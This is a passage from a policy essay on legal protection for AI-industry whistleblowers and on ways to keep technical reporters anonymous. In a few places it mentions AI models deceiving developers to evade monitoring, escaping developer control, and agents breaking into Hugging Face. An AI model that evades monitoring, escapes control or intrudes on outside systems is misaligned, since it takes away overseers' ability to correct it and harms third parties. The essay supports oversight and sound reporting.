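The strongest protection goes only to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident could be a death resulting from the theft of a model or from its developer losing control of it, or it could be a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who trains models and notices one evading its monitors might not, because someone else is responsible for handling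 that risk.

A covered employee can report either a danger or a violation. To report a danger, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

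- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

This leaves out many serious harms. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to hurt themselves would probably not qualify, because the injuries would come from separate incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the kind of conduct the law covers, but to be protected, an employee who had predicted it would have needed good reason to fear more than $1 billion in damage or dozens of casualties.

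The rule on violations can cover much smaller problems. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report that her company skipped a test its framework had promised, without showing that anyone was likely to get hurt. However, the company writes the framework, and if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, she will struggle to show that a bad test broke the promise. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

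A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to collect reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

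Employees outside the risk teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. An engineer who trains models could report that the company had ignored its framework, but she would have no clear protection if she reported a danger that involved no legal violation.

### The anonymous channel

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

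SB 53's monthly update requirement is a good rule. In practice, it requires a system that anonymous reporters can log back in to, which investigators can also use to ask them questions. An employee who gets three updates in a row with no progress also knows it may be time to contact the Attorney General.

The quarterly rule makes it harder for directors to say later that nobody told them. But the exception covers only accused officers and directors, so a company could still send a report to an accused manager lower down, as a Boeing quality investigator says happened with his report. SB 53 also doesn't require the people who investigate to be independent or to understand the technology.

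The company must accept anonymous reports that employees make in good faith, but the law forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for her belief. An honest employee with weak evidence can therefore report a concern and still have no protection if her managers work out who she is.

If compliance lawyers run the reporting channel, an employee's report to them may fall outside SB 53's list of protected recipients, because they are neither her superiors nor covered employees. A court would probably protect her anyway, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, but lawmakers could easily fix the wording.

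### What she can win

A covered employee can sue without first complaining to an agency, and the burdens of proof are the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

She can also ask for a temporary order, such as one that keeps her in her job during the case. The court should grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it has to consider whether the company's conduct would scare other employees out of reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. These orders may be the most valuable part of the law, given that Trevor Murray's case against UBS took 14 years.

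SB 53 does not set the amount of damages for retaliation and leaves that to other California laws. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to companies that break the transparency rules, not to those that retaliate against whistleblowers.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, much as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. A company could not make a safety researcher promise never to make a protected report to the Attorney General, though it could probably still ask her not to criticise it in the press.

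### Is the narrow scope justified?

The bill changed considerably before the governor signed it on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, describes Assembly amendments of 5 September that added the transparency rules. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

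A committee analysis from the California Assembly lists labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the protection narrow. Staff at AI companies often argue about safety, so if any warning counted, almost any researcher who lost her job could point to one she had given. She would then have to show only that it contributed to the decision. A high threshold keeps ordinary technical disagreements out of court. People who assess risks for a living are also less likely to mistake normal behaviour for a disaster, which matters if the Attorney General's office has few staff who can tell the difference.

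These arguments support the harm threshold better than the restriction to certain jobs. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger, and that requirement alone should exclude most weak reports. The job restriction mainly excludes people who meet this standard but whose jobs aren't covered. Covering them would not release trade secrets to the press either, because the law protects disclosures only to public officials and colleagues.

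### The first year

California does not have to publish any figures on these reports until 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General's annual reports begin. Those will contain anonymised totals for the employee reports that the office has reviewed, so they will omit any sent only through a company's own channel, which is probably where most go. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, which protects the people who made them but prevents outsiders from checking how the state handled them.

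Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's early choices, such as how to triage information about AI incidents, will affect how the state manages these risks for years. Early choices about how to handle employees' reports will probably have similarly lasting effects. If the Attorney General's lawyers can't judge whether a test was sound, they may not act on a technical warning, even though the law protects the person who sent it.

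### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

For now, federal law protects AI whistleblowers mainly when their reports also concern other wrongdoing, such as the securities violations that Sarbanes-Oxley covers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would go much further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, in any job at a company of any size. They could report violations of federal law related to AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

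That danger does not have to involve breaking the law. LawAI, a legal research group, considers this the bill's most important feature. Sayidali and colleagues note that Congress has used the same standard for federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Under a test like that, a high chance that a model would injure five people next month could well count as a danger, although it would not in California.

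Sayidali and colleagues therefore call the federal approach considerably broader than SB 53. It is broader for reports of dangers, but their comparison leaves out SB 53's protection for reports of violations, which requires no minimum level of harm. An employee who knows that her company broke its own framework might be better off in California, because the only violations the federal bill covers are violations of federal law.

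Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that the phrase about failing to respond appropriately makes the whistleblower show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. They would delete the phrase because they fear an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

The objection is sound but slightly overstated, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the company's response was inadequate, even if she can't prove it or turns out to be wrong. The bigger difficulty is for the first person to notice a danger. If she tells her manager the day she discovers it, the company has not yet failed to respond, so the bill, read literally, might protect that report less than a later one.

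The protection covers disclosures to supervisors, colleagues with authority to investigate, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. As in California, it does not cover disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

### Double back pay and the problem of equity

A whistleblower who wins a case under the bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Her employer could not force her into arbitration, which usually keeps disputes out of public view.

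Double back pay may not cover much of what AI researchers lose when they are fired, because they often receive much of their pay in equity. Suppose a company fires a researcher with a $300,000 salary and $2 million in equity she has not yet earned, and she finds a similar job six months later. Double back pay on her salary would be $300,000. Gitau and colleagues explain that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, so she might recover nothing for it. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

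The bill would also require a researcher to complain first to the Labor Department, which rarely finds in employees' favour. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, she could move to federal court if the department took more than 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but only for someone who has already filed a complaint with the department. It borrows its complaint procedure from AIR21, the aviation statute, which has a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies this, a researcher who relies on the six-year limit and waits until day 91 to complain may well lose her claim. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints failed because they were filed too late.

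Gitau and colleagues also suggest presuming retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. They would ban threats to a person's visa too, which matters for employees who would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. The fine seems especially useful, because without it a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might decide that getting rid of a critic is worth two years' pay.

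### Where the bills stand in Congress

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee on the day he introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, shows no action since then and lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that they submitted their amendment on 24 June 2026, one of more than 200 that senators submitted that day. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later but did not have to.

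Sayidali and colleagues call the defence-bill amendment's protections nearly identical to those in Grassley's 2025 bill. They present its coverage of contractors as an improvement, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors. Congress had not enacted the defence bill by early December, so the amendment was not law either.

The other main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. Most of its whistleblower section follows Grassley's bill, including double back pay and the bar on forced arbitration, but it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law.

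The draft may still protect reports of dangers that break no law, because it also covers disclosures listed in the whistleblower law for federal employees, which include substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If courts applied that list to private companies, the draft would protect such reports whether or not the company had responded appropriately. But a company could argue that a list written for federal employees does not apply to a private laboratory. The draft would protect these reports much more reliably if it named such dangers directly.

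The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would spare state laws of general application, so California's general whistleblower law should survive, but SB 53's special protections might not. Covered employees could then have an uncertain federal right to report catastrophic dangers instead of a clear state one. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

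In July, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on part of the draft. The bill proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to work on it in September and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

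### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Like SB 53, they require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Their main benefit for whistleblowers may be indirect. Once a company is legally required to report an incident, an employee who reveals that it didn't is disclosing a violation of the law, and general whistleblower laws usually protect such disclosures.

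The general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois also go further than California's. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's practices pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body. Illinois added a similar rule to its general law in January 2025, so New York is no longer the only exception.

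In the European Union, people can report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and return to a secure inbox to read updates and answer questions.

The EU's whistleblower directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act explicitly only on 2 August 2026, about eight months after the tool was launched. Until then, an employee who used the tool was protected only if her report also involved something the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

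### One evaluator under five sets of rules

Suppose an AI company pays a small evaluation firm to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company chooses the test settings, which no law specifies, and the firm runs the test. One of the firm's evaluators thinks the settings kept the model from performing as well as it could, so its low score means very little. She thinks there is a 5% chance the model will contribute to serious harm, and she can report her concern without breaking any law.

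| Rules | In force? | Could she sue if her own firm fired her? | Could she sue if the AI company retaliated? | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Doubtful | Attorney General, federal authorities, some colleagues |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Yes | Probably not | Regulators, Congress, her own firm |
| Great American AI Act | No | Uncertain | Probably not | Regulators, Congress, her own firm |
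| New York's general law | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Her supervisor, public bodies |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach | Probably, on the same condition | Her firm, authorities, sometimes the public |

The 5% estimate does not disqualify her under any of these laws, because none sets a minimum probability. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe there is a material risk, so she can think the harm will probably never happen and still qualify. The size of the harm matters more in California. A 5% chance of an outbreak that kills hundreds of people is surely material. If she fears only that one person might poison a few others, that would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even at a probability of 95%.

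Her bigger problem is that she works for the evaluation firm, not the AI company. SB 53 restrains only frontier developers, and the firm has never trained a frontier model, so it could fire her without violating the law. She might have a claim if the AI company retaliated, because the definition of a covered employee doesn't specify whose employee she must be. But developers have to notify every covered employee of their rights, which would be hard to do for another firm's staff, and internal reports go to people with authority over the employee. Both requirements suggest that lawmakers meant the developer's own staff. If she did the same job on the AI company's payroll, she would almost certainly be covered.

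Grassley's bill would bar her firm from firing her for reporting the bad test to a regulator, a member of Congress or her own managers. The bill protects reports of a company's inadequate response to a known danger, so she would be wise to describe the test that way. But internal reports have to go to someone at her own employer, so she would have no clear protection for telling the AI company, even though it could rerun the test.

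The AI company could also cut off her access to its models. Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, an evaluator in her position has no protection against the AI company. A freelancer whom the company paid directly to run the same test would be covered. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This seems the right fix, since not working for the AI company is what makes outside evaluators useful. Congress did something similar when it protected the employees of federal contractors.

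The defence-bill amendment would presumably protect her in the same way as Grassley's bill. Under the House draft, she would also need a court to accept that the list of disclosures for federal employees applies to her, because she is reporting a danger rather than a violation.

New York's law would probably protect her against her own firm, because the firm ran the test and she believes the test created a danger. If the AI company had run the test and only sent her the results, her case would be weaker, because the law concerns the practices of a person's own employer. The same is broadly true in Illinois.

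The EU directive suits her best. It explicitly covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and can also protect the firm she works for. She would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A badly run test may be one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. If she worked in San Francisco, she could still send her concerns to the AI Office, but the directive would probably not stop an American firm from firing her.

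## Staying anonymous when few people know the facts

The evaluator who doubts a biological weapons test has patchy legal protection at best, so she may prefer to report her concern anonymously. But a technical report can identify its author even without a name on it, because few people understand the subject, computer systems log who opened which files, and the author has often already objected in a meeting.

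### Twelve readers and one known critic

Suppose twelve people at an AI company can read a test result, and one of them reports it anonymously to the board. The manager responsible wants to know who sent the report. If he guesses at random, he has a one in twelve chance of being right. Then he checks the access log and finds that only four people opened the result that week. If the sender is one of those four, the manager's chance of guessing correctly rises to one in four.

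One of the four had argued openly that the test was too weak. Suppose the manager thinks she is ten times as likely to have sent the report as any of the other three. The probability that she sent it is then 10/(10 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 10/13, or about 77%. For each of the others it is about 8%.

Her objection did more to identify her than the log did. With the objection but no log, the manager would have put the probability that she was the source at 10/21, or 48%. The ten-to-one ratio is invented and few managers would calculate a probability, but many would reason this way informally, as Jes Staley did when he guessed where the author of the Barclays letter had worked.

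The number of people who could have made a report, known as the anonymity set, is a poor guide to how safe any one of them is. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) point out that anonymity is greatest when everyone in the set is equally likely to be the source, and that a system can protect a group well overall while leaving a "likely suspect" exposed.

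The manager may also be wrong. If one of the three quiet colleagues sent the report, he will still be 77% sure it was the critic, and he may punish her for something she didn't do. Because suspicion falls on open critics, engineers who might want to report anonymously later have a reason to keep quiet in meetings, even though an open objection is often the quickest way to get a bad test fixed.

### Clues in the text

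Writing style can further narrow down who wrote a report. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) calls methods that identify authors by their style "unsettlingly effective" even when the writer has carefully left out personal information, and mentions whistleblowing as a case where this matters. An employer is well placed to use these methods because it already has years of its employees' emails to compare with the report.

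*Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) reports a test in which a simple program used word frequencies to identify which of seven people at Enron wrote each email. The program scored 0.825, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.143.

The substance of an expert's report also contains clues to the expert's identity. *ECHO* (2026), a study of whether anonymous peer reviews can be linked to the reviewers' other work, started with signed reviews and had to remove identifying details first. The basic cleaning removed names, email addresses, affiliations and statements of expertise. A stricter version also hid web links, citations of the reviewer's own name, the titles of the reviewer's papers and any sentence about the reviewer's own work.

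To stay anonymous, a whistleblower would have to remove details that could identify her, even though some may be her best evidence, such as the experiment she ran herself or the memo she wrote about it in March. If she removes only the obvious identifiers, she may have a false sense of privacy, because the remaining details can still reveal who she is (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025, *A False Sense of Privacy*).

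### Rewriting the report

An intermediary can reword a report before passing it on. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) tested this by paying strangers an average of 12 cents to rewrite a review. Among 1,000 authors, a program's first guess was right 77.5% of the time with the original reviews but only 10% of the time with the rewritten ones. Rewriting helped much less among 40 authors, where the figure fell from 95% to 55%, and the number of people who understand a particular safety test is usually well below 40.

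Software for disguising writing style has a mixed record. In the Enron test, JAMDEC barely reduced the score, from 0.825 to 0.816. One version of another tool, StyleRemix, raised it to 0.970, perhaps because it changed each person's writing in a consistent way. The paper's own method cut the score to 0.221. But the paper tested it against fairly simple programs and leaves attacks by large language models to future work, though an employer could easily use such a model today.

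Even if a reporter's writing style is perfectly disguised, the facts in the report can still identify her. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a gap between rewrites that are readable but leak identifying information and rewrites that are private but less useful. In a technical warning, the details that make it useful are often the same ones that reveal who wrote it. Suppose the engineer who doubts the valve test writes that the third run was 40 degrees too cold. An intermediary who changes this to "there are concerns about testing" protects her but leaves the investigator with nothing to check. By contrast, NASA can remove identifying details from a report about a confusing chart and keep it useful, because many pilots use the same chart.

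The intermediary must also know enough engineering to see which details matter. Someone who doesn't might remove the temperature, which readers need to understand the risk, and keep the date of the meeting where the discloser complained about it, which could identify her.

### Messages, delay and wider access

Two-way anonymous messaging partly solves this problem. The author can begin with a vague report, add details only when the investigator needs them, and explain why a detail would expose her. But each answer can shrink the set of suspects. Suppose the investigator asks whether she saw the raw measurements, which only she and one of the other three had opened. If her "yes" gets back to the manager, the probability that he has the right person rises from 77% to 91%. The messages also give him more of her writing to compare. No messaging system can erase the log of what she opened before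 she sent her report.

She could wait. If all twelve people have opened the result by the time she reports, the access log will no longer help the manager, who will be back to 48%. He may also have forgotten who said what in the meeting. Waiting makes more sense for fraud than for most technical risks, because a false invoice will still be false in three months, while a company could release a dangerous model next week.

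A company can also give more people access to its safety records. If 90 other people regularly read the test results and could plausibly have written the report, the critic's share falls to 10/100, or 10%. They have to open the results, because permission to read a file doesn't protect the critic if the access log lists only four readers. Automatically sending every result to the whole group would solve this problem.

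Wider access would probably also improve safety, since more people could spot a bad test. But more people could also leak the results or have their passwords stolen. That is a serious objection when the test concerns biological weapons, and less serious for most other safety records.

### Waiting for a second report

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose a way to help people who are afraid of being the only one to complain. The whistleblower gives her report to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until someone else files a matching one, then forwards both.

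They designed this mainly for sexual harassment, where the first person to complain often has her credibility attacked before others come forward. They also suggest it for corporate and government whistleblowing. A person who deposits a report doesn't know whether hers is the first or the one that triggers the release. Unless the two people reporting have secretly cooperated, the second can't have copied the first, so two similar accounts are much stronger evidence than a public accusation that others later join.

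Ayres and Unkovic expect escrow to work best where people report too little and where more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing. A doubtful test result fits the second condition fairly well, since all four people who opened it saw the same numbers.

The escrow releases the critic's warning only if at least one of the other three people files a matching report. If each has a 10% chance of filing one, the chance that at least one does is only 27%. Nearly three times out of four, the warning stays in escrow while the danger remains. Ayres and Unkovic call these reports "orphaned" and would let people stop waiting and complain directly at any time. They also accept that an escrow could do harm by attracting reports that people would otherwise have sent straight to the authorities.

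The intermediary also has to decide whether two reports match. In harassment cases, it can start from the name of the accused, although Ayres and Unkovic think it is hard to decide whether a complaint about crude jokes matches one about demands for sex. Technical reports are even harder to match. If one engineer writes that the valve test was too cold and another that it used too few valves, the intermediary needs some expertise to judge whether they are describing the same problem.

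Escrow doesn't make reporters harder to identify. If the board receives reports from two of the four people who opened a result, and all four are equally likely to have reported, each has a 50% chance of being a reporter, compared with 25% if there were only one report. Escrow does give reporters support, because a company will find it harder to dismiss two people who independently noticed the same thing.

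### How hard garbling works

Another method, hard garbling, protects people by deliberately adding false complaints. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) mathematically analysed the problem that led to this method. If a company investigates a manager only when an employee complains, he can infer from an investigation that she complained, so he can threaten her in advance. If the company sometimes investigates without a complaint, he can infer much less.

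In a survey, a computer can randomly record some "no" answers as "yes" but never changes a "yes". Anyone with a recorded "yes" can therefore claim that they answered "no" and the computer changed it.

The company can still work out how many people really said yes. Call the true rate t, the recorded rate r and the garbling rate g, which is the share of "no" answers that the computer changes. The recorded "yes" answers are the real ones plus the changed ones:

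r = t + g(1 − t), so t = (r − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose a company asks its 800 employees whether a manager has discouraged them from raising a safety concern. The computer changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" (g = 0.20) and records 280 "yes" answers in total (r = 0.35). The true rate is (0.35 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 18.75%, which is 150 people. The other 650 said no, and the computer changed 130 of those answers to "yes".

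A recorded "yes" has a 54% chance (150/280) of being genuine. That doesn't prove that any particular person complained, but it would help a vindictive manager who got hold of the list, because without it he would have put each employee's chance of having complained at about 19%. He would also know that everyone with a recorded "no" had really said no. Hard garbling works only if he is unwilling to punish people who have an almost even chance of not having complained, or if the company would stop him.

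An older method, randomised response, leaves the garbling to the employee. She might roll a die in private and answer the sensitive question only if it lands on certain numbers. But a frightened employee can give the safest answer whatever the die shows. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, conclude that randomised response is in theory no better than asking directly, because employees who fear retaliation face the same choice. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling did better than direct questions.

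### The experiment in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2024), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested hard garbling at two factories of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Between September and November 2021, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The workers knew that senior managers would see the results, which makes the experiment more realistic than an ordinary academic survey.

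The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling at a rate of 20%. Interviewers told the second group that the system might change a "no" to a "yes" and would record at least one in five answers as "yes". The researchers also varied whether interviewers spent time building rapport and whether they asked for the supervisor's name and the worker's production team.

| Behaviour by supervisor | Rate in comparison group | Effect of hard garbling | Estimated rate with hard garbling |
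|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 points | 13.6% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 points | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 points | 7.7% |

The last column, from VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), includes workers who also received the other changes, so the columns don't add up exactly. Neither rapport nor leaving out the supervisor's name had a clear effect on its own.

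These are large effects. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that reporting rose by 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment. But the percentages are high partly because so few people reported either when asked directly. The estimates are also imprecise, and based on the standard errors, the true increase in reports of physical harassment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 8.1 percentage points.

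The interviewers' scripts also differed in how they reassured workers. Workers in the garbling group heard that it was "safe to report an issue" and that their answers were "fully protected". The direct script did not include those words, although every worker received a general promise of confidentiality. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the reassurance, and a few workers may have made false complaints because they felt safe doing so. Still, the increase appeared for all three kinds of harassment, and the laboratory results point the same way, so deniability likely accounts for much of it.

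The experiment also gives some evidence about escrow. Among teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who reported it. For threats, the figure was 17%. An escrow that waited for two matching reports would have missed most of these cases. The number missed would depend on how the escrow defined a match. In a 2022 draft with somewhat different estimates, Boudreau and colleagues found a second reporter in 57% of affected teams when any kind of harassment counted, but in only 13.5% when both reports had to be about physical harassment.

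Nobody knows whether the benefits would last. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers might respond with harsher retaliation, and that workers might learn to make false complaints about managers who behave well. Either would make yearly changes in the number of complaints hard to interpret.

### Why garbling suits surveys and not detailed warnings

Having a computer change some "no" answers to "yes" gives people who answered "yes" deniability, because every "yes" looks the same. The evidence that makes a technical report useful removes that deniability, because a computer can't turn "I have nothing to report" into a convincing account of a valve test with the temperatures attached. Even if someone wrote fake reports to hide the real ones, investigators would waste time on them, and an expert who checked the evidence would soon know which were genuine.

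Garbled answers are also too weak as evidence to justify serious action against anyone. The researchers suggested that a company could respond to one with training or a closer yearly review, but would have to investigate further before firing a manager. Likewise, a company shouldn't cancel a product release because of a "yes" that may have come from a random number generator.

Garbling could help show whether a problem is widespread. The NRC relied on interviews at Saint Lucie, and some of the most frightened operators may not have admitted their fear to an interviewer. An AI company could use garbling to ask its technical staff whether they had seen a safety result presented misleadingly, or whether they would be afraid to report one. A high rate of "yes" answers in one department would give the company a reason to look there, without any one person having to take responsibility for the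 accusation.

The department would have to be fairly large. With 800 employees and the rates above, the random changes would usually leave the estimate within about three percentage points of the true rate. With 40 employees, it could easily be off by 14 points. If the company surveyed only the four people who had opened the test result, and all of them answered "no", there would still be a 59% chance of at least one recorded "yes".

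## What a channel for technical risk needs that a fraud line does not

Even if a channel hides who sent a warning, whether the warning leads to useful action depends on who receives it and what they can do about it. Channels in finance, nuclear power, aviation and AI differ a lot on both.

The last column below shows the percentage of retaliation complaints that ended in a merit finding or a settlement, from OSHA's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. OSHA handles these complaints regardless of which channel the employee used, so the percentages reflect the industries more than the channels.

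| Channel | Recipient | Anonymity offered | Reports | Share acted on | Retaliation outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotlines, all industries, 2025 | Employer | Anonymous, often with an inbox for replies | 1.65 per 100 employees (median) | 44% of decided cases substantiated (median) | No figure |
| SEC, fiscal 2025 | Regulator | Anonymous, through a lawyer if the person wants an award | About 27,000, including 12,000 from two people | No figure; 48 people received awards | 21% (Sarbanes-Oxley) |
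| NRC, 2024 | Regulator | Anonymous or confidential, with exceptions | 261 | 18% substantiated for reactors, 39% for other materials | 28% (nuclear statute) |
| NASA's reporting system | Independent body | Confidential, then anonymous once NASA removes the name | Over 10,000 a month | About one alert per 280 reports since 1976 | 19% (aviation statute) |
| AI companies' own channels | Employer | Anonymous at several companies | No figure | No figure | No figure |
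| EU AI Office, since November 2025 | Regulator | Anonymous or confidential | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The AI rows are mostly empty because neither the companies nor the AI Office appears to have published any figures. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* launched a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and results. Five of the six companies it targeted had not published even their policies.

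A written policy is weak evidence that people who report concerns will be protected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft at 75% for its speak-up culture, quoting the company's statement that employees can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation. Barclays had a similar policy in 2016, when its chief executive tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

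A fraud line and a channel for technical risk both let an employee go around her manager, and both keep her name from at least some of the people who might punish her. If that protection fails, she depends in either case on a slow legal process run by somebody else. The engineer who doubts the valve test needs all of this as much as the clerk with the false invoice, but she also needs several things that a fraud line doesn't offer.

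### Warnings about things that are legal

A fraud investigator tries to establish whether someone broke a rule. If the engineer's company followed every rule but tested the valve at too low a temperature, the investigator correctly finds no violation and closes the case with the valve unchanged.

Asking for evidence of a danger instead of a violation is better, but it can still exclude good warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how to make a government-led project to build very powerful AI safer, points out that a whistleblower may struggle to meet the "substantial and specific danger" standard that protects employees of US government contractors. The nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance, and experts assess them very differently.

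This is less of a problem in court than it seems, because the person reporting usually needs only a reasonable belief. But it is a good reason not to use the legal standard to decide which reports to read. The NRC accepts any claim of "inadequacy" and applies the legal tests later. That seems right, since refusing a good report could do far more harm than spending an hour on a weak one.

The EU's AI Office also accepts reports that whistleblower law does not cover. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, the office accepts reports about activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", while the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the law. An employee could use the channel as the office intends and have no protection if her employer found out. The office should state this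 clearly on the form.

### Who would pay for a warning that prevents harm?

Awards paid from penalties don't suit technical warnings, because a successful warning leaves nothing to penalise. If an engineer's warning leads a company to repeat a valve test and fix the valve, the company pays no fine, so the engineer gets no award.

A regulator could instead charge developers an annual fee. Suppose it collected $5 million a year and divided the money equally among the people behind 30 serious warnings. Each would get about $167,000, a large sum for the clerk but not for an AI researcher with $2 million in equity at stake.

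The money could also come from an existing fund. The SEC's award fund earned $16.2 million in interest in fiscal 2025, and the law already allows it one use besides awards, which is paying for some of the work of the SEC's inspector general. Congress could let the SEC use the interest to reward warnings that prevented harm without leading to a penalty. This would make most sense for technical problems in finance, such as a faulty trading model. Rewarding warnings about valves or chatbots would be harder to justify, because the fund's money comes from securities cases.

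A third model comes from software companies, many of which pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws, whether or not anyone has broken a law. But the company decides what a flaw is worth, and these schemes usually exclude employees, whose job already includes finding faults.

There are also reasons not to pay for technical warnings. Fraud whistleblowers are paid only after a court or regulator has established that they were right, but experts may still disagree about a technical warning, so each payment could start a second argument about who was correct. Money could also make colleagues suspicious of an engineer's motives, or tempt her to hold a problem back for the regulator instead of raising it at the next meeting. The NRC gets reports from plant employees without paying for them.

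Nearly all the evidence in favor of awards concerns fraud. Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments* cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that awards encourage people to come forward. But a channel for technical risk may not need many more reports if it has too few experts to read the ones it already gets.

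Covering people's losses seems a better use of the money than prizes. If ten of the 30 people with serious warnings lost their jobs, paying each a year's salary of $300,000 would cost $3 million, well within the $5 million fund. An employee who expects to be fired could send in a warning to get the money, so the fund should pay only for warnings that an expert has judged reasonable, whether or not they prove correct.

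### Why the first reader has to be an expert

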